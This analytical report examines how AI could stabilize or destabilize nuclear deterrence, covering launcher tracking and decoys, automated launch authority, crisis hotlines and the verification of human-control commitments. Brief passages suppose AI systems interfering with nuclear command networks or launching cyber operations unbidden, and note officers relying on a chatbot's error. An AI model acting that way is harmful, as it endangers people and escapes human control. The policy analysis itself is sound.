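AI can also help a country hide its launchers. Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that states can use AI for deception, so it may increase uncertainty in war rather than reduce it. Software could schedule a launcher's movements for the gaps between satellite passes, or design decoys that fool image-recognition programs. If a country hides 50 real launchers among 200 decoys and the attacker cannot tell them apart, the attacker has to hit 250 targets to destroy all 50. It also has to assume that the country has kept some launchers out of sight altogether.

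Decoys and other forms of deception are a good reason to doubt that AI will make a disarming first strike practical, but they do less to reduce the fear of one. Decoys reassure their owner only if the owner knows they work, and a rival that has seen through them will not reveal it. Both sides could therefore improve their deception for years and still become more anxious. Successful deception also fills intelligence systems with false information, which could make a crisis harder to understand.

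The two views predict different behaviour. If deception keeps up with tracking, and governments believe it does, mobile forces should keep to their usual patterns and launch times should not shorten. If tracking outpaces deception, or governments think it does, states that rely on mobile missiles should change their postures more than states that rely on submarines, which are harder to track.

### Chinese companies and American forces

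In 2026, two Chinese companies showed how much of a large military force AI can track using data that anyone can buy or download. *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how MizarVision and Jing'an Technology, both from Hangzhou, published details of American deployments around the start of the war with Iran.

MizarVision uses AI to search satellite images, flight signals and ship-tracking data. Images that social media users attributed to the company showed two aircraft carrier groups heading to the Middle East, and the number and types of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Jing'an said it had tracked more than 100 American warships and dozens of aircraft over a few days and recorded more than 100,000 movements. It also released what it described as radio communication between two B-2 stealth bombers.

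There are good reasons to doubt the Chinese firms' claims. Jing'an later deleted the recording, and American officials and former intelligence analysts are sceptical that Chinese firms can break into stealth bombers' communications. A person in China's private defence industry said MizarVision had no real-time access to American satellite images. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suspects the publicity partly makes up for Beijing's embarrassment at being surprised by the American operation to capture Venezuela's president. MizarVision says it had followed the build-up to that operation months in advance.

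Even if every claim were true, aircraft carriers and crowded airfields are far easier to find than nuclear forces that are trying to hide. The B-2 is one of two American nuclear bombers, but the United States relies on submarines for its most secure retaliation, and neither company is known to have found a submarine. The most relevant claim is MizarVision's, that it can follow the transport of American medium-range missiles in Asia "in real time". The missiles use mobile launchers but are not nuclear, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim.

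The companies' work is probably better evidence of fear than of capability. One American official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the main concern was intent, even if the capability was not there yet. Asked whether adversaries were passing intelligence to Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the United States knew about it and "ultimately we move things around". He was talking about conventional forces and foreign intelligence in general, not these two companies. But this is the first step of the route described above: a military moves its forces because it thinks others can see them.

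China's government has more surveillance resources than these firms. According to the Department of Defense, China had more than 500 satellites capable of surveillance by the end of 2024, and its military is fielding automated detection and tracking from low orbit. The department's stated concern is that China could track American and allied forces in general, not nuclear submarines in particular.

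### Confidence and the temptation to automate

Horowitz expects a state's reaction to AI to depend on how secure it already feels. A government that is sure it could retaliate after any attack gains little from a faster but less reliable system, while one that fears quickly losing its ability to retaliate might accept the risk. Horowitz therefore expects the United States to keep AI out of the most dangerous roles, and thinks North Korea or even Pakistan could be more tempted by automation. This could explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of the nuclear system.

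AI that helps one country track another's nuclear forces could make the second country less confident that those forces would survive an attack, and so push it to automate nuclear launch when it otherwise would not have. This could happen even if the first country used AI only in conventional intelligence.

Russia doesn't fit the argument well. It has about 1,800 deployed long-range warheads and 13 missile submarines, which should be enough to guarantee retaliation, yet it has shown the most interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. It said it had tested the Poseidon nuclear torpedo in October 2025, and in November it launched the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine designed to carry Poseidon. The submarine may enter service in late 2026.

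Horowitz attributes Russia's interest to weak conventional forces, which make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it is a different cause from doubt about whether its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. The theory also depends on a state's confidence in those forces, which outsiders cannot measure directly. If they infer low confidence from automation, they cannot then use the automation as evidence for the theory. A fair test needs a separate measure of confidence, such as the share of a state's warheads on submarines at sea, and a prediction made before the state adopts any automation.

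Horowitz also suggests that some of the same states might automate because autocrats often distrust their own officers, and software could reduce the number of people who might refuse an order. If North Korea automated part of its launch procedure, it could be guarding against an American strike, a disloyal general, or both. The two motives would be easier to tell apart in a democracy with a vulnerable arsenal, where leaders have less reason to distrust their officers.

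### Automated launch and longer decisions

The clearest sign that AI is destabilizing deterrence would be a rule that lets a military release launch authority or fire on a machine's warning without a person confirming it. A treaty's expiry or a nearby war can easily explain a higher alert level, but neither gives a government much reason to remove the person who checks the warning. A smaller sign would be a cut in the number of officers on watch. Horowitz worries that a military that fully trusted its warning software might make such a cut, leaving nobody to question its warnings as Petrov did in 1983.

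The Soviet Perimeter system came closest to automated retaliation. In most accounts, it would hand over launch authority only after detecting a nuclear attack and getting no answer from the General Staff, and it would then fire rockets that transmitted the launch order. Such a system is stabilizing in one way, because leaders who are sure of retaliation have less need to act on a doubtful warning. But a false detection combined with a broken communication line could transfer authority when there had been no attack. Perimeter did not use machine learning, so its existence is not evidence about modern AI, but an upgrade that let AI judge whether an attack had happened would be.

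Outsiders might not learn that a government has automated nuclear retaliation. Automation might make the threat of retaliation more credible, a possibility researchers have tested in an experiment, but an automatic threat deters only rivals that know about it. A government therefore has a reason to announce such a system. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept its Perimeter system secret, and the Western public learned of it only in the 1990s.

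For the same reason, an observer learns very little from not seeing this sign. Suppose the chance of seeing a state automate launch authority within ten years is 4% if AI destabilizes deterrence and 0.5% if AI stabilizes it. Seeing it would have a likelihood ratio of 8 and raise a 50% estimate that AI is destabilizing deterrence to 89%. Not seeing it would lower the estimate only to 49%.

The most favourable sign would be a longer decision time, which is different from a longer warning time. If new software confirms an attack two minutes sooner, a leader who had eight minutes to decide now has ten, unless the military also moves the launch deadline two minutes earlier. Announcements about faster software show only the time saved in processing. To learn whether the leader has longer to decide, an observer would also need to know the deadline, perhaps from a published procedure or an official's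 account of an exercise.

A state could give its leaders far more time to decide by dropping the plan to launch before impact. The Arms Control Association urges governments to move away from prompt retaliation for this reason. Outsiders might see drills in which forces retaliate only after absorbing an attack, or inspectors might confirm that crews had taken warheads off missiles. Russia and the United States still defend high alert, and China is moving towards it. Any of the three could lower its alert level without AI, through a treaty or an order. The change could be attributed to AI only if faster or more reliable confirmation of an attack had persuaded officials that they could safely wait.

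## Use of crisis communication channels

A leader who gains two minutes to assess a warning could use them to ask the rival government what is happening, but only if a direct line exists and someone answers. Governments have set up several such lines since the 1960s. Outsiders can count some of the messages, but frequent messages may reflect either many emergencies or a good habit of communicating.

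### What each channel carries

Leaders' hotlines carry urgent messages between heads of government. The line between Washington and Moscow was built for text rather than speech. In *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis*, a Pentagon paper from about 1976, Drennon estimated that a short message could reach Moscow within five minutes and that translating an incoming one took about ten minutes. By then, the only use of the line that former presidents had disclosed was during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war.

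Military hotlines connect defence ministries or commanders, who use them to discuss forces operating near each other. India and Pakistan have one between their directors general of military operations.

Nuclear risk reduction centres handle more routine traffic. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how two American senators proposed them in 1983 as a place to manage nuclear incidents and discuss doctrine. The centres that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1987 had the narrower job of passing on the notifications their treaties required. Staff are on duty around the clock and test the line every two hours.

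Many of these notifications are meant to stop one side from mistaking a test or an exercise for an attack. The United States and Russia have had an agreement since 1988 to announce launches of long-range missiles. Russia and China have a similar agreement, and India and Pakistan tell each other about missile tests.

### Six messages agreed in advance

By Drennon's figures, a question and its answer would take 5 + 10 + 5 + 10 = 30 minutes if Moscow translated as slowly as Washington. A long-range missile would land in that time, and the total doesn't include any time either government needed to find out what had happened.

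In a protocol of September 1976, which took effect in March 1977, the two governments shortened the first step. Each message consists of the word ATOM and a number. Both sides already hold the full text that each code stands for, so the code itself needs no translation.

| Code | Situation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident may involve a nuclear detonation | Inform |
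| ATOM 222 | Missile-warning systems have detected unidentified objects | Ask |
| ATOM 333 | Something has interfered with missile-warning systems or their communications | Ask |
| ATOM 444 | A non-nuclear missile has gone astray after a failed launch | Inform |
| ATOM 555 | The sender might misread the other side's actions in an unexplained nuclear incident | Ask |
| ATOM 666 | The other side might misread the sender's actions in an unexplained nuclear incident | Inform |

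A government that receives one of the three questions must urgently send what it knows. The coded question ATOM 222 would fit a false alarm like the one in October 1979, when a radar in Oregon reported a submarine-launched missile. But Odom later told Brzezinski that the call had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive. Even a coded question would have used up that time before Moscow could reply.

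A coded message would be unusually good evidence for an outside observer because its meaning is fixed, but it would be hard for the observer to learn that anyone had sent it.

### Notifications before and after New START

New START produced the best public count of messages between nuclear rivals. By about 2020, the United States and Russia had exchanged 19,852 notifications, or roughly 2,200 a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. Gottemoeller and Zhukov obtained later figures from the director of the American centre.

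| Year | Received from Russia | Sent to Russia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,035 | 1,172 | 2,207 |
| 2018 | 941 | 1,479 | 2,420 |
| 2019 | 854 | 1,514 | 2,368 |
| 2020 | 825 | 1,295 | 2,120 |
| 2021 | 677 | 1,027 | 1,704 |
| 2022 | 891 | 1,182 | 2,073 |

The total number of messages rose by 22% in 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and President Putin declared a "special duty regime" for its nuclear forces. The treaty required notifications about routine matters, so the total mostly reflected routine reporting. Using it as a measure of safety would make 2022 appear safer than 2021.

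The end of the notification series was more informative. Russia stopped sending notifications and other treaty data on February 28, 2023, according to the State Department (2025). The United States kept sending its own notifications until June, hoping Russia would resume. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that when New START expired, the United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits.

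The 1988 agreement on missile launches does not depend on New START. Both governments said in 2023 that they would keep to the 1988 agreement, and their centres kept exchanging test messages. On the day New START expired, a Russian military analyst quoted in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* urged both countries to continue their launch notifications. He described the practice as part of New START, although the 1988 agreement also requires it. His appeal does not show whether the messages continued, and the American centre's figures stop at 2022.

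China's practice of notifying the United States of missile launches is less formal. It gave Washington some notice before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. In 2023, US national security adviser Jake Sullivan proposed that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France notify each other of launches.

Some launch counts reflect administrative practice more than launch activity. The American centre also handles messages under the Hague Code of Conduct, a wider arrangement for announcing missile and space launches. It recorded no incoming messages under the code in 2017 or 2018, but 66 in 2022. Other countries certainly launched rockets in 2017 and 2018, so the change must come from how they sent the messages or how the centre recorded them.

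### How much the channels help

Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the risk reduction centres make accidental war less likely, relying mainly on two episodes. In one, on September 11, 2001, the United States raised its alert level while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. The deputy secretary of state used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia".

The other episode is the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995. Norwegian scientists had told the Russian foreign ministry about it, but for unknown reasons the notice never reached the officers watching the radars. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it would have reached them if it had gone through the Russian centre, which is part of the defence ministry.

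This is plausible, but two episodes are not enough to show how much the centres reduce the risk. In 2001 Moscow had little reason to expect an American attack, and Putin was the first foreign leader to call President Bush. The Norwegian case is more useful as a warning about measurement, because it would count as a success if we measured only the number of notices sent.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov do not estimate how much crisis communication channels reduce risk, and they acknowledge that there is little public evidence of cause and effect. The model by Barrett and colleagues gives a rough idea of where a reduction could come from. Drennon allowed five minutes for sending a message. In a crisis, officers would have less time than that to resolve an alarm about a submarine-launched missile, and they would already resolve nearly all alarms about land-based missiles on their own. On these figures,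 a call made after an alarm adds little. Most of the benefit would come from notices sent before a launch, which prevent the alarm, and from calls in slower crises at sea or on a border.

### India, Pakistan and the crises of 2026

India's strikes on May 7, 2025 began a four-day conflict with Pakistan. The two countries' directors general of military operations first spoke directly on the afternoon of May 10, in the call that settled the ceasefire, according to The Independent. The time to first direct contact was more than three days. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* warns that misinformation and missing data complicate any account of the conflict.

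The line itself seems to have worked. BasisPoint Insight's *India Agrees To Ceasefire, Military Asserts Pakistan Air Defence Rendered Untenable* (2025) reports that, according to India's foreign secretary, Pakistan's director general made the call. Open's *IAF pounding of air bases, command and military infra* (2025) adds that Pakistan had asked for contact early that morning, and that India accepted partly because it had met many of its objectives. India's director general, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said that he had tried to reach his counterpart just after the first strikes and that Pakistan had refused. These are Indian accounts, and the two governments disagree about much of what happened. If they are right, each side put off talking while it thought fighting served it better, a reason unrelated to AI.

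The governments may also still have been in touch while the military line was silent, because the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were all involved in the diplomacy and could pass messages between them.

Much less is known about how governments used their crisis channels in 2026. It is unclear whether American officials contacted Beijing about the Chinese ship that the United States nearly boarded that spring. A call might have produced a denial, but it could also have warned the crew, and Washington might not have believed the denial. In 1993, Chinese denials did not end the *Yinhe* affair.

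Official statements describe military communication channels between the United States and China as improving. In July 2026, a Pentagon official called communication between the two militaries "stronger than it has been in years", according to Stars and Stripes (2026). In September, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", in the words of Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026).

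The U.S.-China working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3 and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Two weeks later, disagreements inside the American administration were slowing work on the two countries' memorandum on preventing military incidents, according to a South China Morning Post report summarized in Tserkovny's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026).

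All of this evidence is about meetings and doesn't show whether anyone would answer in a crisis. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

### Separating emergencies from good habits

The share of serious incidents after which rivals talk is a better measure of their communication habits than the number of calls. If two rivals talk after three of four incidents one year and five of ten the next, the number of calls rises by two thirds, but the share falls from 75% to 50%. Reports of the share also have to include the number of incidents.

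| Reading | If AI is stabilizing | If AI is destabilizing | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents followed by contact | Rises, as faster analysis leaves time to call | Falls, as leaders act on the software's assessment | Political refusals, mediators, secrecy about incidents |
| Time from incident to first contact | Falls, with more calls before forces move | Rises, with more calls after forces move | Fighting that one side thinks it is winning |
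| Time for a message to reach the official who needs it | Falls, as software speeds up translation | Rises, as staff check for forgeries | Staffing, reorganized ministries |
| Share of routine tests answered | Rises, as software finds faults early | Falls, as AI-assisted cyberattacks disrupt lines | Ageing equipment, damaged cables |

Routine tests provide by far the most data. Testing a line every two hours produces 4,380 results a year, so a failing line would show up within days. But the tests measure only the equipment and the duty staff. The American and Russian centres kept answering each other after Russia suspended New START, which shows that a line can pass its tests while political relations collapse.

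Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest measuring how long agencies take to translate and pass on routine messages. Before 1995, this could have shown that notices to the Russian foreign ministry were not reaching the radar crews. Governments could publish the average time without revealing the messages' contents.

Analysts should measure the time to first contact from a fixed starting point, such as the first strike or the first movement of forces. They should also record who tried to call, who refused and whether a third country carried messages. Without those details, they could wrongly attribute the three days in May 2025 to a broken telephone line.

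### How AI could help or harm a channel

Translation is the most obvious use of AI in crisis communication channels. If software cut each translation from ten minutes to one, the 30-minute exchange calculated from Drennon's figures would take 12 minutes. A person would still have to check the wording, because a mistranslated condition or threat could be worse than a delay. AI could also help staff authenticate messages by flagging any that depart from the usual format or timing.

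Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, is among those who hope that faster warning will give leaders time to de-escalate. Observers might see leaders use that time to call each other over crisis channels. If warnings arrive earlier and leaders still do not call, they have used the extra time for something else, perhaps preparing a response.

Forgery is the clearest danger. Software that imitates a leader's voice threatens ordinary telephone calls more than a dedicated text line, because a forger would have to break into the text line itself. Fake recordings could still do harm if they circulated publicly during a crisis. Officials would then have more reason to use the secure line to deny false claims, so its traffic would rise because AI had made the situation worse.

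### A channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. Either government might then have only minutes to judge whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports that their proposals included a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI.

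Later that month, the US and China agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The American text refers to "SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text refers to "AI incidents". Both are quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

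Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China should each be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own AI models. But by mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

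The 1976 protocol was far more specific. Its code ATOM 333 covers interference with missile-warning systems and their communications, which is close to what the experts feared. However, the protocol applies only between Washington and Moscow. A similar list for AI could include a code for "our system has entered your network without our permission". The receiving government might not believe it, since a deliberate attacker could send the same message. The message would be more credible if it explained how to stop the intrusion and arrived before the other side had noticed it.

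The decision to create the hotline is weak evidence of whether AI is stabilizing or destabilizing deterrence. Governments might want one because AI is already making crises more dangerous, or because it is an easy precaution. The first warning sent over it would also be ambiguous, since it would show both that an AI system had failed and that a government was willing to admit it. The time between discovering the failure and sending the warning would be more informative, especially if the two governments had agreed beforehand on which failures to report.

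## Commitments to human control and whether they can be verified

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither offered the other a way to verify that control. As of December 2026, no states have an agreement to verify human control over nuclear weapons.

Under a commitment to human control, a person, not a machine, decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Observers can track these commitments through statements, votes and laws, which are easy to find and date. It is much harder to verify whether a military does what its government has promised.

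### From statements to inspections

One way to rank commitments is by how much they let other governments check.

| Type of commitment | What a government does | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral statement | Announces its own policy | United States, 2022 |
| Joint statement | Affirms a principle together with others | France, Britain and the United States, 2022; a summit text that Pakistan also endorsed, 2024; China and the United States, 2024 |
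| Shared definitions | Agrees what counts as control, and over which systems | None |
| Reporting | Regularly tells others how it applies the rule | None |
| Inspection | Lets others see for themselves | None |

In its 2022 nuclear posture review, the Biden administration made an unusually broad commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment from the decision to the warnings and advice behind it. France, Britain and the United States used similar language that year in a working paper on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). So did the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, as the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* recounts.

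The statement by Biden and Xi is narrower than the Blueprint. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information that leads to it, so software could write a leader's entire briefing without either government breaking its word. China had declined to endorse the Blueprint two months earlier, but the document's wording may not have been the reason. Saalman (2026) notes in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* that China has largely held back from Western-driven forums on military AI.

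Five of the nine nuclear states (the United States, Britain, France, Pakistan and China) have each endorsed at least one text on human control of nuclear weapons. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had no clear official position on AI in nuclear systems. A looser definition of commitment could raise the count to seven by including Russia and India. The commander of Russia's missile forces has spoken against replacing people, though only in an interview, and India told a UN group in 2025 that human judgement is essential in using autonomous weapons, though it was not talking about nuclear weapons.

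None of these texts is legally binding. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

American legislation goes only a little further. In 2023, members of both houses of Congress introduced a bill to ban federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacks "meaningful human control", but it did not pass. The defence authorization act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. A spending ban would have been stronger, because auditors can trace money and Congress can withhold it. Neither measure would give Russia or China a way to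 verify American compliance.

### Votes and meetings in 2025 and 2026

On November 6, 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States and Russia voted against both this resolution and a more general one on military AI, which the committee approved by 166 to 5, with five abstentions. The nuclear resolution had 51 fewer supporters, mostly because more states abstained.

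The full UN General Assembly adopted its text on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on December 1. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from the Indian think tank ORF, calls it a cautious step whose effect is limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. In 2026, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, a separate subject from nuclear command, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

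The main nuclear meetings of 2026 added nothing public on human control. The NPT review conference ended in May without an agreed outcome document, and the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) reports that the conference failed to address AI and nuclear weapons.

In the week of October 5, officials from the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain held one of their occasional consultations on nuclear doctrine in New York. France, which chairs the group, had proposed an agenda that included "measures to reduce strategic risks", which could have included AI. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reported in November that none of the five governments had publicly described what they discussed or whether they agreed on anything. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether AI came up.

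At a UN conference on December 4, seventy-five countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear states boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026).

### What Washington, Moscow and Beijing mean by control

A human is usually said to be "in the loop" if a machine cannot act until a person approves, and "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The difference matters most when nobody responds, perhaps because an attack has cut the communication lines. The first kind of system then does nothing, while the second goes ahead. "Human control" could mean either, and Su and colleagues found that states have not agreed on which meaning they intend or which actions must be left to humans.

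The United States has different rules for nuclear and conventional weapons. It promises a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, but the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz, who helped draft the directive, says it deliberately omits the word "loop" because it wrongly suggests that someone supervises a weapon continuously from launch to impact. In 2023 a State Department advisory board urged the government to resist the phrase "human control" for the same reason. Saalman points out that having separate nuclear and conventional rules could complicate matters for systems that carry either kind of weapon. If AI helps plan a bomber's mission, the standard that applies may depend on whether the bomber is carrying nuclear or conventional weapons.

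Russia's clearest remark comes from Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces. In December 2024 he said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because even the AI that his forces were introducing for routine tasks had not been fully studied. This judgement about the technology could change as the technology improves. In UN discussions of autonomous weapons, Russia has also objected to the idea of "meaningful" control and to any discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement", which an inspector would need to know.

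China's wording has changed twice. In a 2021 paper for the UN, it said that "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control and that people must be able to suspend them at any time, which sounds closer to a human on the loop. The 2024 statement with Biden named nuclear weapons. In a November 2025 white paper, China returned to "relevant weapons systems" and introduced the term "human primacy" in the English version. Saalman takes this as a sign that China's posture is open to ambiguity and change, but the return to the broader phrase is weak evidence of a retreat because that phrase can include nuclear weapons.

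The United States and China mean different things by nuclear command, control and communications. Su and colleagues explain that the American term covers the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision making and directing forces, while the Chinese term refers mainly to the software used in the technical systems of command and control. A joint promise to keep "nuclear command" under human control might therefore cover American early warning but not China's.

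### Why the promise is hard to check

An inspector who counts missile silos can be fairly sure the number will be the same next week, because a silo takes a long time to build. But technicians can replace a program within minutes after the inspector leaves, or keep another copy on a computer the inspector never sees. A program that drafts launch orders may differ from one that sends them by only a single permission setting.

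Cryptography could let inspectors check whether a program has changed without reading its code. A hash function turns a program into a short string of characters, and changing even one line of the program produces a different string. Inspectors could record the string on one visit and compare it on the next. A match would show that the computer held the same program on both days, but not that the program leaves decisions to people or that no other computer can send a launch order.

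Governments also have good reason to keep their command systems secret. To prove that a person approves every launch, a government might have to show who that person is, where they work and how their approval reaches the missile crews. An enemy could use that information to kill the person or cut their communications with the crews, which would make retaliation less certain.

An even harder problem is that a person can formally decide while software shapes almost everything that person knows. The Arms Control Association warns that commanders under pressure may receive menus of options generated by an algorithm. Suppose a program considers ten responses to a missile warning, removes seven, ranks the other three and rates the warning as 97% likely to be real. If the leader picks one of the three, a human was in the loop, but the program may have removed the option of waiting for more information.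 People also made the decisions when American forces prepared to board the Chinese ship in 2026, but they relied on a chatbot's mistake.

To judge whether people really control a system, an inspector would need to know how often they reject its bad advice. If software gives wrong advice in 5 of 100 cases and officers at one command post catch four of the errors, one gets through. If officers at another post catch none, all five get through, as they would with no officers at all. An inspector who checked only that officers were present could not distinguish the two posts.

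Commitments to human control are much harder to monitor than a nuclear test ban, because a software update in a command bunker produces no signal that a foreign sensor could pick up. Nuclear explosions shake the ground, and many countries have seismic stations, yet states still disagree about testing. The United States accuses China of a secret 10-ton nuclear test in June 2020, and in October 2026 a senior American official argued that the test-ban treaty's monitoring system cannot verify a ban on explosions of every size, as the Arms Control Association reports.

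### What each check would reveal and expose

Several checks could still tell outsiders something, though the more informative ones generally expose more secrets.

| Check | What it would reveal | Secrets it would expose | How a state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe review | Weak points in a state's own command system | None, if the findings stay classified | Ignore the findings |
| Self-assessment questionnaire | Which tasks the state says it leaves to people | Few, if the questions are general | Give false or vague answers |
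| Exchange of test results | Error rates, and how often people reject wrong outputs | Blind spots in sensors and software | Report only favourable tests |
| Observed exercise | Whether officers question the software, and how long they take | Timing, procedures and the layout of command posts | Rehearse a special performance |
| Audit of software and records | What the software may do, and what people did with its output | Nearly everything | Keep a second system elsewhere |

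In a **fail-safe review**, a government looks for ways its nuclear command system could break down or allow an unauthorized launch. The United States began one in 2022. Su and colleagues want future reviews to cover failures of AI models and threats to information security. A rival would learn little beyond the fact that a review had taken place, but governments could share their methods without sharing the results. Su and colleagues compare this with past cooperation on permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. Each side benefits if the other's weapons are safe from accidents and unauthorized use.

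Governments could fill out a questionnaire on whether any system can send a launch order without human action, which tasks use machine learning, and how many people have to agree that a warning is real. India showed that a state can answer some of this safely when it announced in 2003 that only a council chaired by the prime minister can authorize nuclear use, and that a second council advises it and carries out its orders. Answers would also show where definitions differ, such as whether early warning counts as part of nuclear command. A government could lie, but a specific lie is riskier than a vague promise because a leaked document can disprove it.

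Perry World House argues that because military AI often has commercial origins, some of the standards and testing practices for it are already public, and an agreement could refer to them. Two governments could adopt the same public test method and exchange only totals, such as "officers rejected 42 of 50 planted errors". Totals reveal little, but a government could easily invent them. Results detailed enough to convince a rival might also show it which missile trajectories the software fails to recognize.

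Visitors observing an exercise would learn most if they could choose when to insert a false AI recommendation. If they inserted ten and the officers accepted them all, the visitors could be fairly sure that these officers were not checking properly, because officers who normally catch half of such errors would miss ten in a row only about once in a thousand exercises (0.5^10 ≈ 0.1%). A good result would be less informative, because officers who know that foreigners are watching for errors will probably check more carefully than they would on an ordinary night shift.

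Auditors could compare the software's permissions with records of its use. If the records showed that an officer had confirmed a complex warning three seconds after it appeared, that would be strong evidence that the confirmation was a formality. A nuclear state is very unlikely to give foreigners this access. Its own legislators or a cleared national auditor could do the audit and publish a short conclusion, but a rival would have to trust them.

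A physical barrier might be easier to check than software. The Arms Control Association suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. One version could be a physical gap between the computers that give advice and the equipment that transmits orders, which a person would have to close with a key. Inspectors could examine the gap without reading any code, although they would need to be confident that no other route existed. This would protect the narrow promise that Biden and Xi made, but it would not safeguard the information that reaches the person with the key.

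Perry World House argues that militaries take years to absorb new technology, so the common objection that AI changes too fast for any agreement to last is overstated. This argument defends some checks better than others, since a rule that only a person may transmit a launch order could last for decades, while an audit of a particular program would be out of date after the next update.

### What a promise is worth as evidence

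Political leaders have little desire to let a machine start a nuclear war, so they give up almost nothing by promising not to. Suppose a government that will keep humans in control has an 80% chance of signing such a promise, and one that will quietly automate its launch decisions has a 60% chance. If an observer initially thinks the two kinds of government are equally likely, a signature should raise the observer's confidence that the government will keep humans in control from 50% to only 57%.

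Accepting inspections would be much stronger evidence, because a government with something to hide would probably refuse. If the probability of accepting were 0.5 for a government that keeps its commitment and 0.05 for one that doesn't, the same observer's confidence would rise to 91%.

Refusing to sign is also hard to interpret. The United States voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command even though it has made one of the broadest promises of human control. Some countries without nuclear weapons have objected to such promises because, according to Su and colleagues, their officials worried that endorsing human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Their doubts led the United States to drop the principle from a political declaration on military AI in 2023. A count of votes and signatures would hide these differences in motive.

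These promises are even weaker evidence of whether AI makes nuclear war more or less likely overall. Every nuclear state could keep a person in charge of the launch decision while AI-assisted tracking frightened a rival into putting its missiles on higher alert. Governments could keep the promise in full whether AI was stabilizing or destabilizing deterrence, so a signature has a likelihood ratio close to 1 on that question. Evidence that a government had broken the promise would be far more informative.

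Even an unverified commitment creates a standard for judging later conduct, which is the best reply to this scepticism. Saalman could notice the change in China's 2025 white paper only because China had used more specific words a year earlier. A public promise also gives legislators something to ask about and gives an officer told to remove a safeguard a reason to object. The nuclear test ban treaty shows the value and the limits of such a standard. It has never entered into force, but Washington can still accuse China and Russia of violating its ban on all nuclear explosions. The accusations have not settled anything because there is no evidence that both sides accept.

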